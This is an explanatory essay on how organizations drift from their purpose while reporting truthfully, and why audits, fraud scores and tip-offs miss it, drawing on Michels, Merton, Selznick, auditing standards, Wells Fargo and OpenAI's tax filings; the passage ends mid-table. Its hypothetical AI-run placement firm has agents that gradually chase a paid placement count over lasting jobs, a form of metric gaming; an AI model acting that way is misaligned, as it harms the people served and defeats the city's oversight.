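# Organizations That Drift from Their Purpose While Reporting Honestly, and Why Fraud Detection Misses Them

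## Accurate reports and drifting goals

Goal displacement occurs when an organization stops pursuing the aim its founders gave it and instead pursues something else, such as its own survival, obedience to its own rules, or a number its staff know how to raise. Sociologists have described it in political parties, government offices and development agencies since the early twentieth century. It tends to happen slowly and doesn't require anyone to lie. A charity or company can publish entirely accurate accounts while its work does less and less for the people it was meant to help.

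This is a problem for anyone who supervises from a distance. Donors, taxpayers and shareholders rarely watch the work themselves. They read reports, and they pay auditors and regulators to check whether the reports are true. If the work is at fault but the reports describe it accurately, the auditors and regulators will find nothing wrong.

### An invented job-placement firm

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a city council votes money to get unemployed people into lasting work, and the city hires an AI-run firm to do it. In an AI-run firm, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) make the day-to-day decisions, and people serve as owners, staff or overseers. The city pays the firm only for placements, at $4,000 for each unemployed person placed in a job. The contract sets no minimum length of employment and requires no follow-up.

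In year 1 the firm places 1,000 people and earns $4.0 million. It places 1,400 people and earns $5.6 million in year 2, then places 2,000 and earns $8.0 million in year 3. Twelve months after being placed, 600 of the year 1 group are still employed, compared with only 500 of the year 3 group.

| | Year 1 group | Year 3 group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placements | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| City's payments | $4.0m | $8.0m |
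| Still employed after twelve months | 600 | 500 |
| Share still employed | 60% | 25% |
| Payment per person still employed | about $6,700 | $16,000 |

The city therefore pays twice as much and gets a sixth fewer lasting jobs. Yet every report it receives is true. All 2,000 people exist and started work on the date the firm reported, so an inspector who telephoned every employer would confirm the whole list.

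The move from the first column to the second can be quite ordinary. Suppose warehouses hiring for the Christmas rush fill their vacancies within days, while a permanent post takes weeks of interviews. Agents looking for placements send a few more people to the warehouses each month. They also make fewer calls to people who have already started work, because those calls bring in no money. Placements shift toward short jobs without any owner, overseer or city official choosing them over long ones.

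### Purpose, operating goal, activity, report, outcome

An organization's purpose is what its founders, funders or owners set it up to achieve. In the example, the purpose that matters is the city's, which is to get work that lasts. The firm's owners presumably also want a profit. Many organizations answer to several parties who want different things, so anyone who accuses an organization of drifting from its purpose has to name the party whose purpose they mean.

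The operating goal is what an organization pursues through its decisions, regardless of what is written in its documents. An observer has to infer it from the organization's choices, especially those where two aims conflict. For example, a welder might be able to start at a warehouse on Monday or wait six weeks for a permanent post at a shipyard. If the agents usually hold out for the shipyard, their operating goal is close to the city's purpose, but if they usually choose the warehouse, it is closer to increasing the number of placements.

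An organization has no mind, so talk of its "goal" is shorthand. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, observe that early organizational scholars spent much time on this difficulty and that later research has tended to skip it. The later work treats an organization as a single actor trying to maximize one consistent thing, presumably its own advantage. This convenient assumption hides the gap at issue here, because a firm that doubles its revenue in two years has done well by the standard of its own advantage. An operating goal, as the term is used here, is only a pattern across many decisions, and nobody inside needs to have it in mind.

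Activity is what the organization does, such as interviewing people, making calls and matching people to vacancies. Some of that activity produces output, which is what the organization delivers and can count itself, such as job placements. An outcome is what changes for the people the organization is meant to serve, such as lasting employment. The firm can count output immediately from its own files, but information about outcomes comes later and from elsewhere. Nobody can know how the year 3 group has fared until a year after its last member started work, and by then the city has paid.

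Reporting is faithful when reports match the organization's activity and output, under the rules for such reports. The city's contract asks for placements, so the firm breaks no rule by leaving out what happened to people afterwards. An auditor would not call the omission a misstatement (a difference between what a report says and what the reporting rules require it to say).

An organization's reports can misstate its activity, and its activity can drift from its purpose. Either can happen without the other. A small charity with chaotic files might get nearly everyone it helps into lasting work while its reports are full of errors. The placement firm is the opposite case, because its reports are accurate but its activity has drifted from its purpose. Correcting the charity's books or rechecking the firm's would not put more people in jobs.

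### What drift is, and what it is not

An organization drifts when the gap between its operating goal and its purpose gradually widens without anyone in authority deciding that it should. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a closely related process, the "normalization of deviance", in which a group slowly comes to accept departures from proper practice. Three other causes can produce the same disappointing results in year 3, and each calls for a different response.

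Fraud requires a false statement and an intent to deceive. If the firm had billed the city for 2,000 placements after making 1,700, that would have been fraud, even if all 1,700 jobs had lasted for decades. Fraud and drift can occur together, but neither implies the other.

An incompetent firm pursues the right aim but fails at it. Suppose the agents still steer people towards permanent posts but misjudge employers, which keep going bankrupt. The outcome figures could look just like those of a firm that has drifted. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine offering each firm a method that picks stable employers better but slows placements down a little. Only the incompetent firm would want it, because the drifted firm no longer bases its decisions on whether jobs last.

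An openly decided change gives the organization a new purpose. If the council voted during a recession to pay for any work at all, even jobs lasting a few weeks, the firm's third year would be a success. Residents might think the vote foolish, but unlike with drift, they would know about the change and could argue against it at the next meeting.

The boundaries between these are blurry. Suppose an overseer at the firm notices in year 2 that the shipyard no longer appears in the agents' referrals, but does nothing because revenue looks healthy. That is close to a decision by someone with authority, so calling what follows "drift" understates how deliberate it is.

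Outcomes also depend on the economy, so a fall in outcomes is not the same as drift. A recession could cut the number of lasting jobs at a firm whose operating goal had never changed. A boom could keep people in jobs that the agents had picked only for speed, so that the drift was complete before any outcome figure fell. The drop from 600 to 500 is evidence about the operating goal, but it has to be considered with other evidence.

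The firm does exactly what the city pays it to do under a poor contract that the city wrote, so it is fair to say the firm isn't to blame. But the contract was the same in year 1, when most placements lasted, and the agents' decisions changed while it was in force. The contract explains why nothing reversed that change, and a city that wants lasting placements still needs a way to find out that it has stopped getting them.

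### Michels, Merton and Selznick

The classic source of this idea is *Political Parties*, a 1911 book about socialists by the German-born sociologist Robert Michels. Michels had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party had a democratic constitution and a revolutionary programme, but he argued that it was becoming neither democratic nor revolutionary in practice. He blamed organization itself, writing "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

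In the book excerpt *Oligarchy*, Michels describes a series of small, reasonable steps, beginning with the early leagues of Italian farm workers. A leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authority signed by every member to negotiate wages. Any member could examine the accounts at any time, partly to prevent mistrust and partly so that each would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. This works only on a small scale. As an organization grows, its duties multiply and require skill, so the members hand them to salaried officials, who get used to settling important business alone. The members have to be content with summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry. Michels adds that this happens without any special change in the rules.

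That last remark is close to the definition of drift. On paper, the leader remained an employee of the members. The members lost control because they could no longer follow the work, and even perfectly accurate summaries would not have restored their control.

As power in the party shifted, so did its goals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, one strand of the book concerns a shift from ultimate goals, such as a socialist society, to instrumental ones, above all keeping the organization going. The party's survival came before the revolution, and its officials put more effort into collective bargaining and municipal government. Michels had documented part of this in a 1907 article that compared the party's radical statements with its cautious policy. In his account, growth, the need for quick decisions and the difficulty of consulting a large membership pushed sincere leaders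 to act against norms they accepted.

Michels's claim about oligarchy does not hold as a law. *Michels, Robert* lists ten developments that his book groups under "oligarchy", from the emergence of leaders to the displacement of goals, and reports that later critics thought some of them might occur without the others. Several of the causes were specific to workers' organizations, such as officials' difficulty in returning to factory work. Competition between parties can also force leaders to attend to people outside their own ranks. Nor was Michels a detached observer, since he favored principle regardless of consequences and was later drawn to fascism. *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), a reassessment in the socialist magazine Jacobin, still grants that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional staff, and the idea of drift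 requires only a tendency.

The German officials who turned to bargaining drifted from the founders' purpose, but they were meeting their members' immediate needs, and a worker with a better wage may not have minded giving up on revolution. Whether the drift was a loss depends on whose purpose should have counted, which the definition doesn't specify.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton applied the idea to clerks rather than leaders. His 1940 essay on bureaucracy describes how officials who follow rules as a means to an end come to value following them for its own sake, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." Merton called this displacement of goals. The officials become rigid, insisting on correct procedure even where it no longer helps and adjusting badly to cases that the rules were not written for. Their office's files can still look excellent, because they record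 exactly what the officials have come to care about. Similarly, the placement firm's agents came to treat placements as the goal, rather than as a step towards lasting work.

Philip Selznick, another American sociologist, added outside pressure as a cause of drift. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build electric and navigation works in a historically poor river basin. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) recounts the book's central episode. The Authority chose to run its agricultural programme in cooperation with local agencies. This won it powerful local and national political allies, and it survived long enough to develop its core work in electric power. But it also ended up defending the interests of relatively prosperous farmers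 and opposing conservation policies it was originally supposed to promote.

The Authority's leaders openly made a decision about how to administer a programme. According to Besharov and Khurana, Selznick's lesson is that even well-meaning leaders often fail to see how a seemingly procedural choice will affect an organization's values. An organization can therefore drift from its purpose entirely through deliberate decisions, provided none of them was a decision to change that purpose.

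Selznick's case is also more mixed than a story of decline. Without its allies the Authority might have had no power programme at all, and an organization may have to bend some of its aims to survive. Selznick still saw harm in this. Fifty years after the book, in his talk *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2000), he warned against separating an organization's means from its moral ends, and against letting cooptation (absorbing outside groups into an organization's decisions, usually in return for their support) compromise too many of its goals.

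The cases of one party and one public corporation can show that drift happens and how, but not how often. Selznick's book suggests looking beyond output. An abstract reproduced in *tva and grass roots* (2017) contrasts the book's attention to ideals and to outcomes for society with project managers' usual concern with technical output and efficiency. The Authority's electricity was technical output, and Congress would have learned nothing about what had happened on the farms from a truthful yearly count of it.

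## Why misstatement tests pass an honest firm that has drifted

Checking the Authority's figures more closely would not have helped Congress either, because an auditor could have confirmed every kilowatt-hour without any reason to visit a farm. The inspector who telephones every employer on the placement firm's list is in the same position.

A misstatement test is any procedure that looks for misstatements or signs of them. It compares an organization's reports with its activity and with the reporting rules, but not with its purpose, so more diligence would not make it a test for drift. Auditors' own standards state this limit openly. It applies almost completely to checks of records and less completely to statistical fraud scores and tip-offs.

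### What an auditor's opinion covers

Auditors in many countries follow international standards published by the International Federation of Accountants. Under one of these, *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether management has prepared the financial statements, in all material respects, according to the accounting rules that apply to the organization. An item may be misstated in its amount, classification, presentation or disclosure, through either error or fraud.

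According to the standard's explanatory notes, the opinion therefore does not assure the organization's future viability, nor "the efficiency or effectiveness with which management has conducted the affairs of the entity." An auditor who signs a clean opinion on the placement firm's third year is vouching for $8.0 million of revenue. A council member who takes the signature as a sign that the programme works is mistaken, because auditors expressly exclude that judgment from the opinion.

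IFAC lists several reasons a competent audit can overlook a misstatement: people forge documents or collude, auditors have no power of search, and they must finish in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. More time and wider powers would reduce all of these problems, but they would not help an auditor notice drift, because the auditor isn't looking for it.

The firm's accounts can be fair even if they leave out what the council member might call the most important fact about it. Many frameworks require "fair presentation", which lets an auditor treat missing information as a misstatement even where no specific rule calls for it. But financial statements describe an organization's economic resources and obligations. The firm earned $8.0 million under its contract and owes nobody a refund, so accounts that show this are fair.

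If the contract required the firm to refund $4,000 for each person out of work twelve months after being placed, the year 3 group would cost it $6.0 million in refunds for 1,500 people. An auditor would then have to test how the firm had estimated that sum. The audit leaves out lasting employment because the contract and the reporting rules do, and the city can rewrite the contract. Some public-sector auditors also have wider legal duties, and performance audits, which are common in government, assess whether a programme is effective.

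### Materiality and audit risk

Auditors don't pursue every error. IFAC treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the statements, given its size, its nature or both. Suppose the placement firm's auditor sets the threshold at $80,000, which is 1% of year 3 revenue and equals 20 placements at $4,000 each. The auditor plans the work to have a good chance of noticing 20 false placements among the 2,000, and accepts that three might go unnoticed.

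Auditors use materiality to sort misstatements. They first have to find a departure from the rules, and only then do they weigh how much it matters. If the rules don't require a fact, leaving it out is not a misstatement, however important the fact is. This is why 20 false placements could matter to an auditor when 1,500 people without work do not, even though the 1,500 would influence a decision about renewing the contract.

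The audit risk model has the same limit. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. A common way to write it is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone an item is to misstatement before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the organization's own checks fail to prevent or correct the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. IFAC does not require auditors to multiply these risks, but notes that some find a mathematical model useful for planning. If an auditor wants audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, detection risk can be as high as 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

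All three terms on the right are about misstatement, so drift changes none of them unless it also makes false reports likelier. Good record-keeping does change one. Suppose the placement firm's agents log every placement as it happens and match it to the employer's payroll, which halves control risk to 20%. The auditor can now accept a detection risk of 50% and gather less evidence. That is a sensible use of an auditor's time, but it means that a firm with excellent records gets less outside scrutiny, whatever those records describe. (AI agents can also produce false records, and then a misstatement test has something to find.)

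The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's revised standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, a definition that does not cover drift. Auditors must, however, stay alert for conditions that could lead to fraud, such as an incentive to commit it, an opportunity, or an attitude that excuses it. They also presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, and the board's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), stresses that they should set this presumption aside only in limited circumstances.

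An auditor following these rules could well examine the contract term that lets the placement firm drift. The term pays $4,000 per placement with no follow-up, an obvious incentive to invent placements. The auditor would test whether the placements were real, find that they were, and move on. The IAASB also allows that a small misstatement can be material if managers made it to "manage" a performance indicator, for instance to increase their pay. The placement firm's problem is similar, except that the firm raised its indicator by making more placements.

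### Controls over reports and controls over operations

An organization also checks itself through internal control, and the best-known framework for this does mention purpose. That framework, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), defines internal control as a process designed to give reasonable assurance that an organization will achieve its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. In COSO's account, operations objectives relate to the organization's basic mission and its reason for existing. Reporting objectives concern whether its reports conform to the applicable rules and standards, and compliance objectives concern the law. The University of Arizona's *Objectives and Components of Internal Control* includes non-financial reports under reporting, so the firm's count of placements would belong there.

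Since the categories are separate, an organization can do well on reporting and badly on operations. Managers who follow the framework must at least attend to both, but an outside auditor's opinion on controls may cover only those over financial reporting, as it did in the Wells Fargo case below.

The operations category also has a gap, because COSO places the setting of strategies and objectives outside the internal control process. Within that process, management specifies the objectives, which should be specific, measurable or observable, and tied to a date. "Work that lasts" is hard to put in that form before the end of a financial year, while "2,000 placements by December" is easy. If the firm's managers choose the placement target, a control system that works perfectly will make the drift worse, because it will alert them in any month when placements fall behind, and the agents will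 catch up by calling the warehouses.

COSO asks for relevant objectives that support the organization's strategic direction, so an attentive board could notice that the objective had changed from lasting work to the number of placements. But the board would have to compare the objective with the organization's purpose, which no misstatement test does.

### The argument in terms of odds

A little probability makes the claim exact. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, tells an observer how far to change their mind after seeing a test result:

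odds of drift after the result = odds of drift before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is the chance of getting that result from a firm that has drifted, divided by the chance of getting it from a firm that has not. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence of drift, and a ratio of 0.1 is strong evidence against it. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds of drift.

Suppose the city believes that one in five of its contractors has drifted, or odds of 1 to 4. It hires an auditor to compare each firm's list of placements with employers' payroll records. This test raises an alarm at 80% of firms with a material misstatement. It also raises a false alarm at 2% of honest firms, perhaps because an employer has lost a file.

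An honest firm has a 2% chance of triggering an alarm whether its jobs last ten years or three weeks. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for both an alarm (2% divided by 2%) and a clean result (98% divided by 98%), so the odds of drift remain 1 to 4 after either one. Checking every placement instead of a sample might cut false alarms to 1%, but it would do so equally for both kinds of firm.

The test is still good at detecting misstatements. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 40, so if the city had put the odds of a material misstatement at 1 to 4, an alarm would raise them to 10 to 1. A clean result would lower them to about 1 to 20.

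The argument assumes that the firm's reports match its activity and that the alarm depends only on that match. The city can't be sure of the first assumption when it commissions the audit. Drifted firms may also be more likely to lie, for instance because managers who chase a number will eventually be tempted to invent some of it. Suppose 30% of drifted contractors materially misstate their placements, compared with 10% of the others. With the same auditor, an alarm now raises the chance of drift from 20% to about 39%, and a clean result lowers it to about 17%.

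So a clean audit can be weak evidence against drift, but only because it rules out some of the drifted firms that lie. When a firm has drifted and reports honestly, a clean audit makes the city slightly more confident that the firm has not drifted.

### First digits and the M-score

The second premise is less certain for statistical fraud scores. These are based on patterns in the reported figures that often accompany manipulation, not on a comparison of the reports with the firm's activity.

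One kind of test uses Benford's law, which describes how often figures begin with each digit. In CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013), a tutorial for investment analysts, Dennis McLeavey notes that about 30% of first digits in reports should be 1. The general formula for digit d, log₁₀(1 + 1/d), gives only 4.6% for 9. One reason for the difference is that a sum growing by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from $100 to $200, but only about one year to get from $900 to $1,000, so it spends far longer starting with a 1. People who make figures up tend not to reproduce this pattern.

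The placement firm charges $4,000 per placement, so if it invoices each one separately, every invoice starts with a 4. A naive digit test would flag these invoices in both year 1 and year 3. A competent examiner would know that fixed prices don't follow Benford's law and would test more varied figures, such as payments to suppliers. Genuine supplier payments would probably show much the same digit pattern whether the firm had spent the money on finding lasting jobs or quick ones.

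The M-score is the sum of eight weighted ratios and a constant. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) built the model from the accounts of companies that had manipulated their earnings, using signs of distorted figures and conditions that might tempt a company to distort them. The table calculates the score for the placement firm in year 3, using the weights listed by CFA Institute. It assumes that only the firm's sales have changed since year 2 and that its profit equals its cash flow.

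| Ratio | How it is worked out | Weight | Firm's value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days' sales in receivables | Unpaid customer bills as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 | 1 | 0.920 |
| Gross margin | Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 | 1 | 0.528 |
| Asset quality | Share of assets that are not current assets, property, equipment or securities, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 | 1 | 0.404 |
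| Sales growth | Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 | 1.429 | 1.274 |
| Depreciation | Rate of depreciation, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 | 1 | 0.115 |
| Overheads | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 | 1 | −0.172 |
| Leverage | Debts as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 | 1 | −0.327 |
| Accruals | Profit minus operating cash flow, as a share of assets | 4.679 | 0 | 0 |
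| Constant | | | | −4.840 |
| **M-score** | | | | **−2.10** |

Beneish and later collaborators classed a company as a manipulator if it scored −1.78 or above, so the firm passes with −2.10. It also passed in year 2, with −2.12. With no growth, it would have scored −2.48. If its revenue had doubled in a single year, it would have scored −1.59 and failed. Revenue growth of about 78% would have put it at the threshold.

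None of these results depends on whether the jobs lasted. A firm that doubled its revenue in one year by filling permanent posts at shipyards would also score −1.59 if its other ratios were unchanged. The invented firm doubled its revenue while it drifted, but it did so over two years and stayed below the threshold in both.

Even a company that the model flags may be unlikely to be a manipulator. The model converts the score into a probability with the normal curve, and the cutoff of −1.78 corresponds to a less than 4% chance of manipulation. According to CFA Institute, the cutoff is so low because manipulators lose about 40% of their value in the quarter when they are found out, so an investor does well to tolerate many false alarms to avoid one manipulator. On companies that Beneish had kept aside for testing, the model missed half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the innocent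 companies. Manipulators were therefore about seven times as likely to be flagged as innocent companies (a likelihood ratio of about 7), which makes the model useful for screening.

### When drift changes the figures

A drifted firm behaves differently from one that has not drifted, so its real finances will differ too, and a score built from financial ratios could detect the difference. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 only for a test that does nothing but compare reports with activity.

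The effect of drift on a score is hard to predict. Suppose warehouse vacancies are cheaper to fill, so the firm's gross margin rises from 30% to 40% in year 3, and it makes fewer follow-up calls, so its overheads fall from 20% to 15% of sales. The higher margin lowers the M-score by 0.13, and the lower overheads raise it by 0.04. The firm now scores −2.19, which makes it look slightly less likely to be misstating its accounts than before it drifted.

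Growth, by contrast, could make an alarm evidence of drift. Quick placements let a firm expand quickly, so perhaps 10% of honest drifted firms grow fast enough to raise an alarm, against 5% of other honest firms. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and an alarm would raise the chance of drift from 20% to 33%, which a city should want to know.

Whether it would find out depends on what happens after the test flags the firm. Beneish warns that someone must determine whether a distortion in the figures comes from manipulation or has "another structural root". At the placement firm, an analyst would call the employers, confirm that the growth was real and close the case as a false alarm. The analyst would be right about fraud but would have discarded the evidence of drift.

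Improving a fraud test may make it less able to detect drift. In *The effects of firm growth*, Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh found that a related family of tests, which look for unusual accruals, raised too many false alarms when they ignored a company's growth. They proposed models that allow for growth and performance, and these still identified earnings management in a sample of companies that had restated their accounts. Such models are the better choice for detecting manipulation. But fast growth may be one of the few traces that drift leaves in a set of accounts, and a test that corrects well for growth will not respond to it.

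### Why tip-offs may fail too

Many frauds come to light through tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them. Internal audit came next at 15%, while external audits uncovered only 2–3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The report includes only detected frauds, so it can't show how many others went undetected.

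The argument about odds also applies to tips, even though a person who works at a firm can see much more than its reports, because people report what strikes them as wrong. Occupational fraud, as ACFE defines it, is the deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. The perpetrators tried to conceal it in 89% of cases, most often by creating false paper documents. A colleague who finds a forged invoice knows that something is wrong.

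No one dealing with the placement firm would come across anything like that. The warehouse manager is pleased to have staff within days. A worker whose job ends in January was told it was seasonal, and the city official in charge of the contract sees placements rising every year. Each of them knows about a few cases, none of which is improper, and the change is visible only when someone looks at hundreds of cases together. Employees also provide more than half of all tips about fraud, and an AI-run firm may have few employees.

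The revised audit standard requires auditors to learn how an organization's whistleblower programme works and to treat an allegation of fraud they hear of as suspected fraud. These rules would not oblige an auditor to pursue a complaint such as "They send everyone to the warehouses now", because it does not allege fraud.

Still, tip-offs are more promising than checks of records. A former job adviser could tell the council that the firm has stopped calling the shipyard, which bears directly on the firm's purpose but isn't in any report. Tip-offs fail here because people don't think such things are worth reporting, and a city has some influence over that. If its hotline invited complaints about poor results as well as dishonesty, it might well receive the adviser's call.

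### Wells Fargo and KPMG

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened more than two million accounts that customers had not authorized, according to a letter from four US senators to the bank's auditor, KPMG (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Question Wells Fargo's Independent Auditor KPMG*, 2016). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, settled with the bank in September 2016 and attributed the misconduct to employees seeking credit under an incentive pay scheme. Warren (2017) told the Federal Reserve in a letter that the bank had been dismissing about 1% of the staff in its Community Bank group each year in connection with its sales goals. The senators asked KPMG why it had given the bank clean audit reports throughout 2011 to 2015.

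Doughtie (2016), who was KPMG's chairman and chief executive, replied that the auditors had known about improper sales practices. They had learned of an investigation the bank began in Southern California in 2013, which led it to dismiss several employees, including branch managers. In 2015 they followed a lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney and read a consultant's review of the bank's sales incentives. Doughtie added that senior management and a board committee had the same information.

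KPMG did not think any of this affected its opinion. If an employee spreads a customer's money over several unauthorized accounts, the bank's total deposits stay the same, and the financial statements report only the total. The consultant put the fees on such accounts at less than $5 million over five years, or at most about 0.02% of the bank's 2015 net income of about $23 billion. The auditors also found nobody involved who worked in financial reporting or could influence it. Doughtie stood by the clean reports, including KPMG's conclusion that the bank's controls over financial reporting were effective.

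KPMG knew of illegal conduct that harmed customers and judged it immaterial because it barely altered the totals. The case shows how little an audit opinion may depend on what an organization does to the people it serves. It differs from honest drift because employees broke the law, and an account that no customer asked for is itself a false record. The placement firm's auditor would have even less basis for objecting, since the firm has broken no law and every record is true.

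In April 2017 Warren and Senator Edward Markey disputed KPMG's judgment and raised concerns with the regulator that oversees American auditors (*Senators Raise Concerns with Accounting Regulator about Wells Fargo Auditor KPMG*, 2017). They argued that the bank's own independent directors had since blamed its corporate structure and misconduct by its top executives, which was hard to reconcile with effective controls. The executives' role could matter a good deal because, under the international fraud standard, even a trivial fraud by senior managers is ordinarily material, since it casts doubt on their integrity. That standard did not govern this American audit, but another auditor might have been stricter than KPMG under the existing rules. That auditor would still have been asking whether the executives could be trusted to prepare the bank's financial statements, not whether the bank was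 treating its customers well.

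## Reading truthful records against the stated purpose

Someone who wanted to know how Wells Fargo treated its customers could have learned a great deal from the documents that KPMG's auditors read and set aside. This suggests a simple remedy for drift that wouldn't require a new kind of audit. If an organization reports honestly, its records already contain the evidence, and a reader only has to compare them with the organization's purpose instead of with the facts.

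The placement firm's reports, for example, name every employer. Suppose warehouses took 200 of the 1,000 people it placed in year 1 and 1,400 of the 2,000 it placed in year 3. A council member who remembers that the city wanted lasting work could go through the lists in an afternoon and see that the warehouses' share had risen from 20% to 70%, without waiting for the twelve-month employment figures.

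This comparison can change our estimate of whether a firm has drifted, while checking placements against payrolls cannot. Suppose such a jump appears at 90% of contractors that have drifted and at 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises an initial 20% chance of drift to 60%. The method works better when a firm is honest, because it has no reason to disguise the warehouses. Engineers may leave similar evidence, as NASA's did when they recorded anomalies on shuttle flights.

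Nonprofits are a good test of whether honest records are enough to reveal drift, because they have to put their purpose in writing. Most American charities file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which makes it public. On the full form they describe their mission, report what they spent on their largest programmes, and declare any significant new, changed or discontinued programme. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the mission field carries legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption.

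### Administrative and programmatic drift

Tremblay-Boire's *Change Can Be Good* describes two ways a nonprofit's resources can be diverted from its mission. In administrative drift, administration and fundraising crowd out programmes. In programmatic drift, the organization adopts programmes that don't fit its mission because it needs the money that comes with them.

Tremblay-Boire traces both kinds of drift to dependence on funders. A charity with one or two large funders can't easily refuse them, so it is prone to programmatic drift. For example, a foundation might encourage a food bank to start a career counselling service, since many people need food because they are unemployed. The food bank could protect itself by finding more funders, but each would require its own applications and reports, which would increase the risk of administrative drift. Government money increases both risks,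 because governments often want services for a wider public and impose more paperwork. Competition for grants also increases both risks once it is severe enough for a charity to feel threatened.

The two kinds of drift would look quite different in the food bank's accounts. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Before | After administrative drift | After programmatic drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
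| Food | $800,000 | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Career counselling | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Administration and fundraising | $200,000 | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Share spent on programmes | 80% | 65% | 80% |

A donor who looked only at the bottom row would notice administrative drift but miss programmatic drift. To find programmatic drift, the donor would have to read what the programmes were and check how much of the food bank's income came from a single source.

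In 2011 Tremblay-Boire asked 52 Canadian charities about funding and mission, choosing them at random from the non-religious charities in a government directory. Fifteen said that a funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three had complied, and one of those later changed back. Competition for funding seemed to matter more. Of the 22 charities that found funding harder to get than five years earlier, six often or always had trouble balancing funding with their mission, compared with two of the 22 that found it no harder.

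The numbers are small, and Tremblay-Boire acknowledges that some charities may have been reluctant to admit giving in. The survey also detects pressure better than drift. A director can remember and refuse a foundation's demand for a new programme, but there is no such demand when a charity changes through small steps that seem sensible to its own staff.

### The share of spending on programmes

The programme-spending ratio is a charity's spending on programmes divided by its total spending. Donors can work it out from a tax return in a minute, and administrative drift should make it fall steadily.

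Tremblay-Boire's survey gives some reason to watch for it. Of the 39 charities that described how they used the information they collected for funders, 15 gathered it separately from their own evaluations. They did this work to keep their funding, and it may do little for the people they serve. Still, 34 of the 52 charities thought their funders' requirements were appropriate.

A falling ratio can also be a good sign. A charity that trains its managers or replaces a bad filing system will spend less on programmes that year and perhaps run them better for the next ten years. Tremblay-Boire warns that charities tend to put off such spending and lose time and money as a result.

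A charity can drift from its purpose while the share of its spending that goes to programmes rises. In the earlier example, the placement firm's gross margin rose from 30% to 40% of sales while its overheads fell from 20% to 15%. If a charity had the same costs and counted everything except overheads as programme spending, its ratio would have improved from 78% to 80% as it moved people into short jobs. An hour spent on a shipyard post and an hour on a warehouse post both count as programme spending. The categories describe the type of cost, so they can't show who was served or how well.

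OpenAI is a more extreme case. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit business under its control in 2019. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists $10.9 million in programme spending, or 83.6% of its $13.0 million in total spending. For 2024, it reported $7.7 million out of $7.8 million, or 98.7%. By this measure, the nonprofit became more devoted to its mission during a period when critics thought it was moving away from it.

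The ratio covers only the nonprofit's own spending, so it doesn't show whether the for-profit business served the mission. According to Claims Journal (2026), investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024. That is about 850 times what the nonprofit spent that year. Yet the nonprofit lists the business's work among its own accomplishments on both returns, including the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and free access to a later model, o1-mini, in 2024.

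Further down, the 2024 return lists every large grant by recipient and purpose. About $6.3 million of the $7.6 million in grants went to AI safety, mostly for research at universities. These entries are far better evidence of what the nonprofit did with its own money than the 98.7% figure, but a reader can learn little from them about the much larger business it controlled.

The ratio also ignores money that an organization holds and doesn't spend. In an October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about a quarter in the business. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) values the foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, roughly 0.025% of that sum. It would be unfair to call this drift, since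 the restructuring was only two months old. But if the foundation gave away just as little for the next decade, its programme-spending ratio could still be close to 100%.

### OpenAI's mission statements

The mission statement on an organization's tax return states the purpose its officers are willing to declare that year, so an edit looks like direct evidence that the purpose has changed. Willison extracted OpenAI's mission statement from its returns for 2016 to 2024 and traced each edit.

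| Tax year | Statement or change |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI, distribute the benefits widely and share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to work as part of a larger community and share plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
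| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI now plans to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
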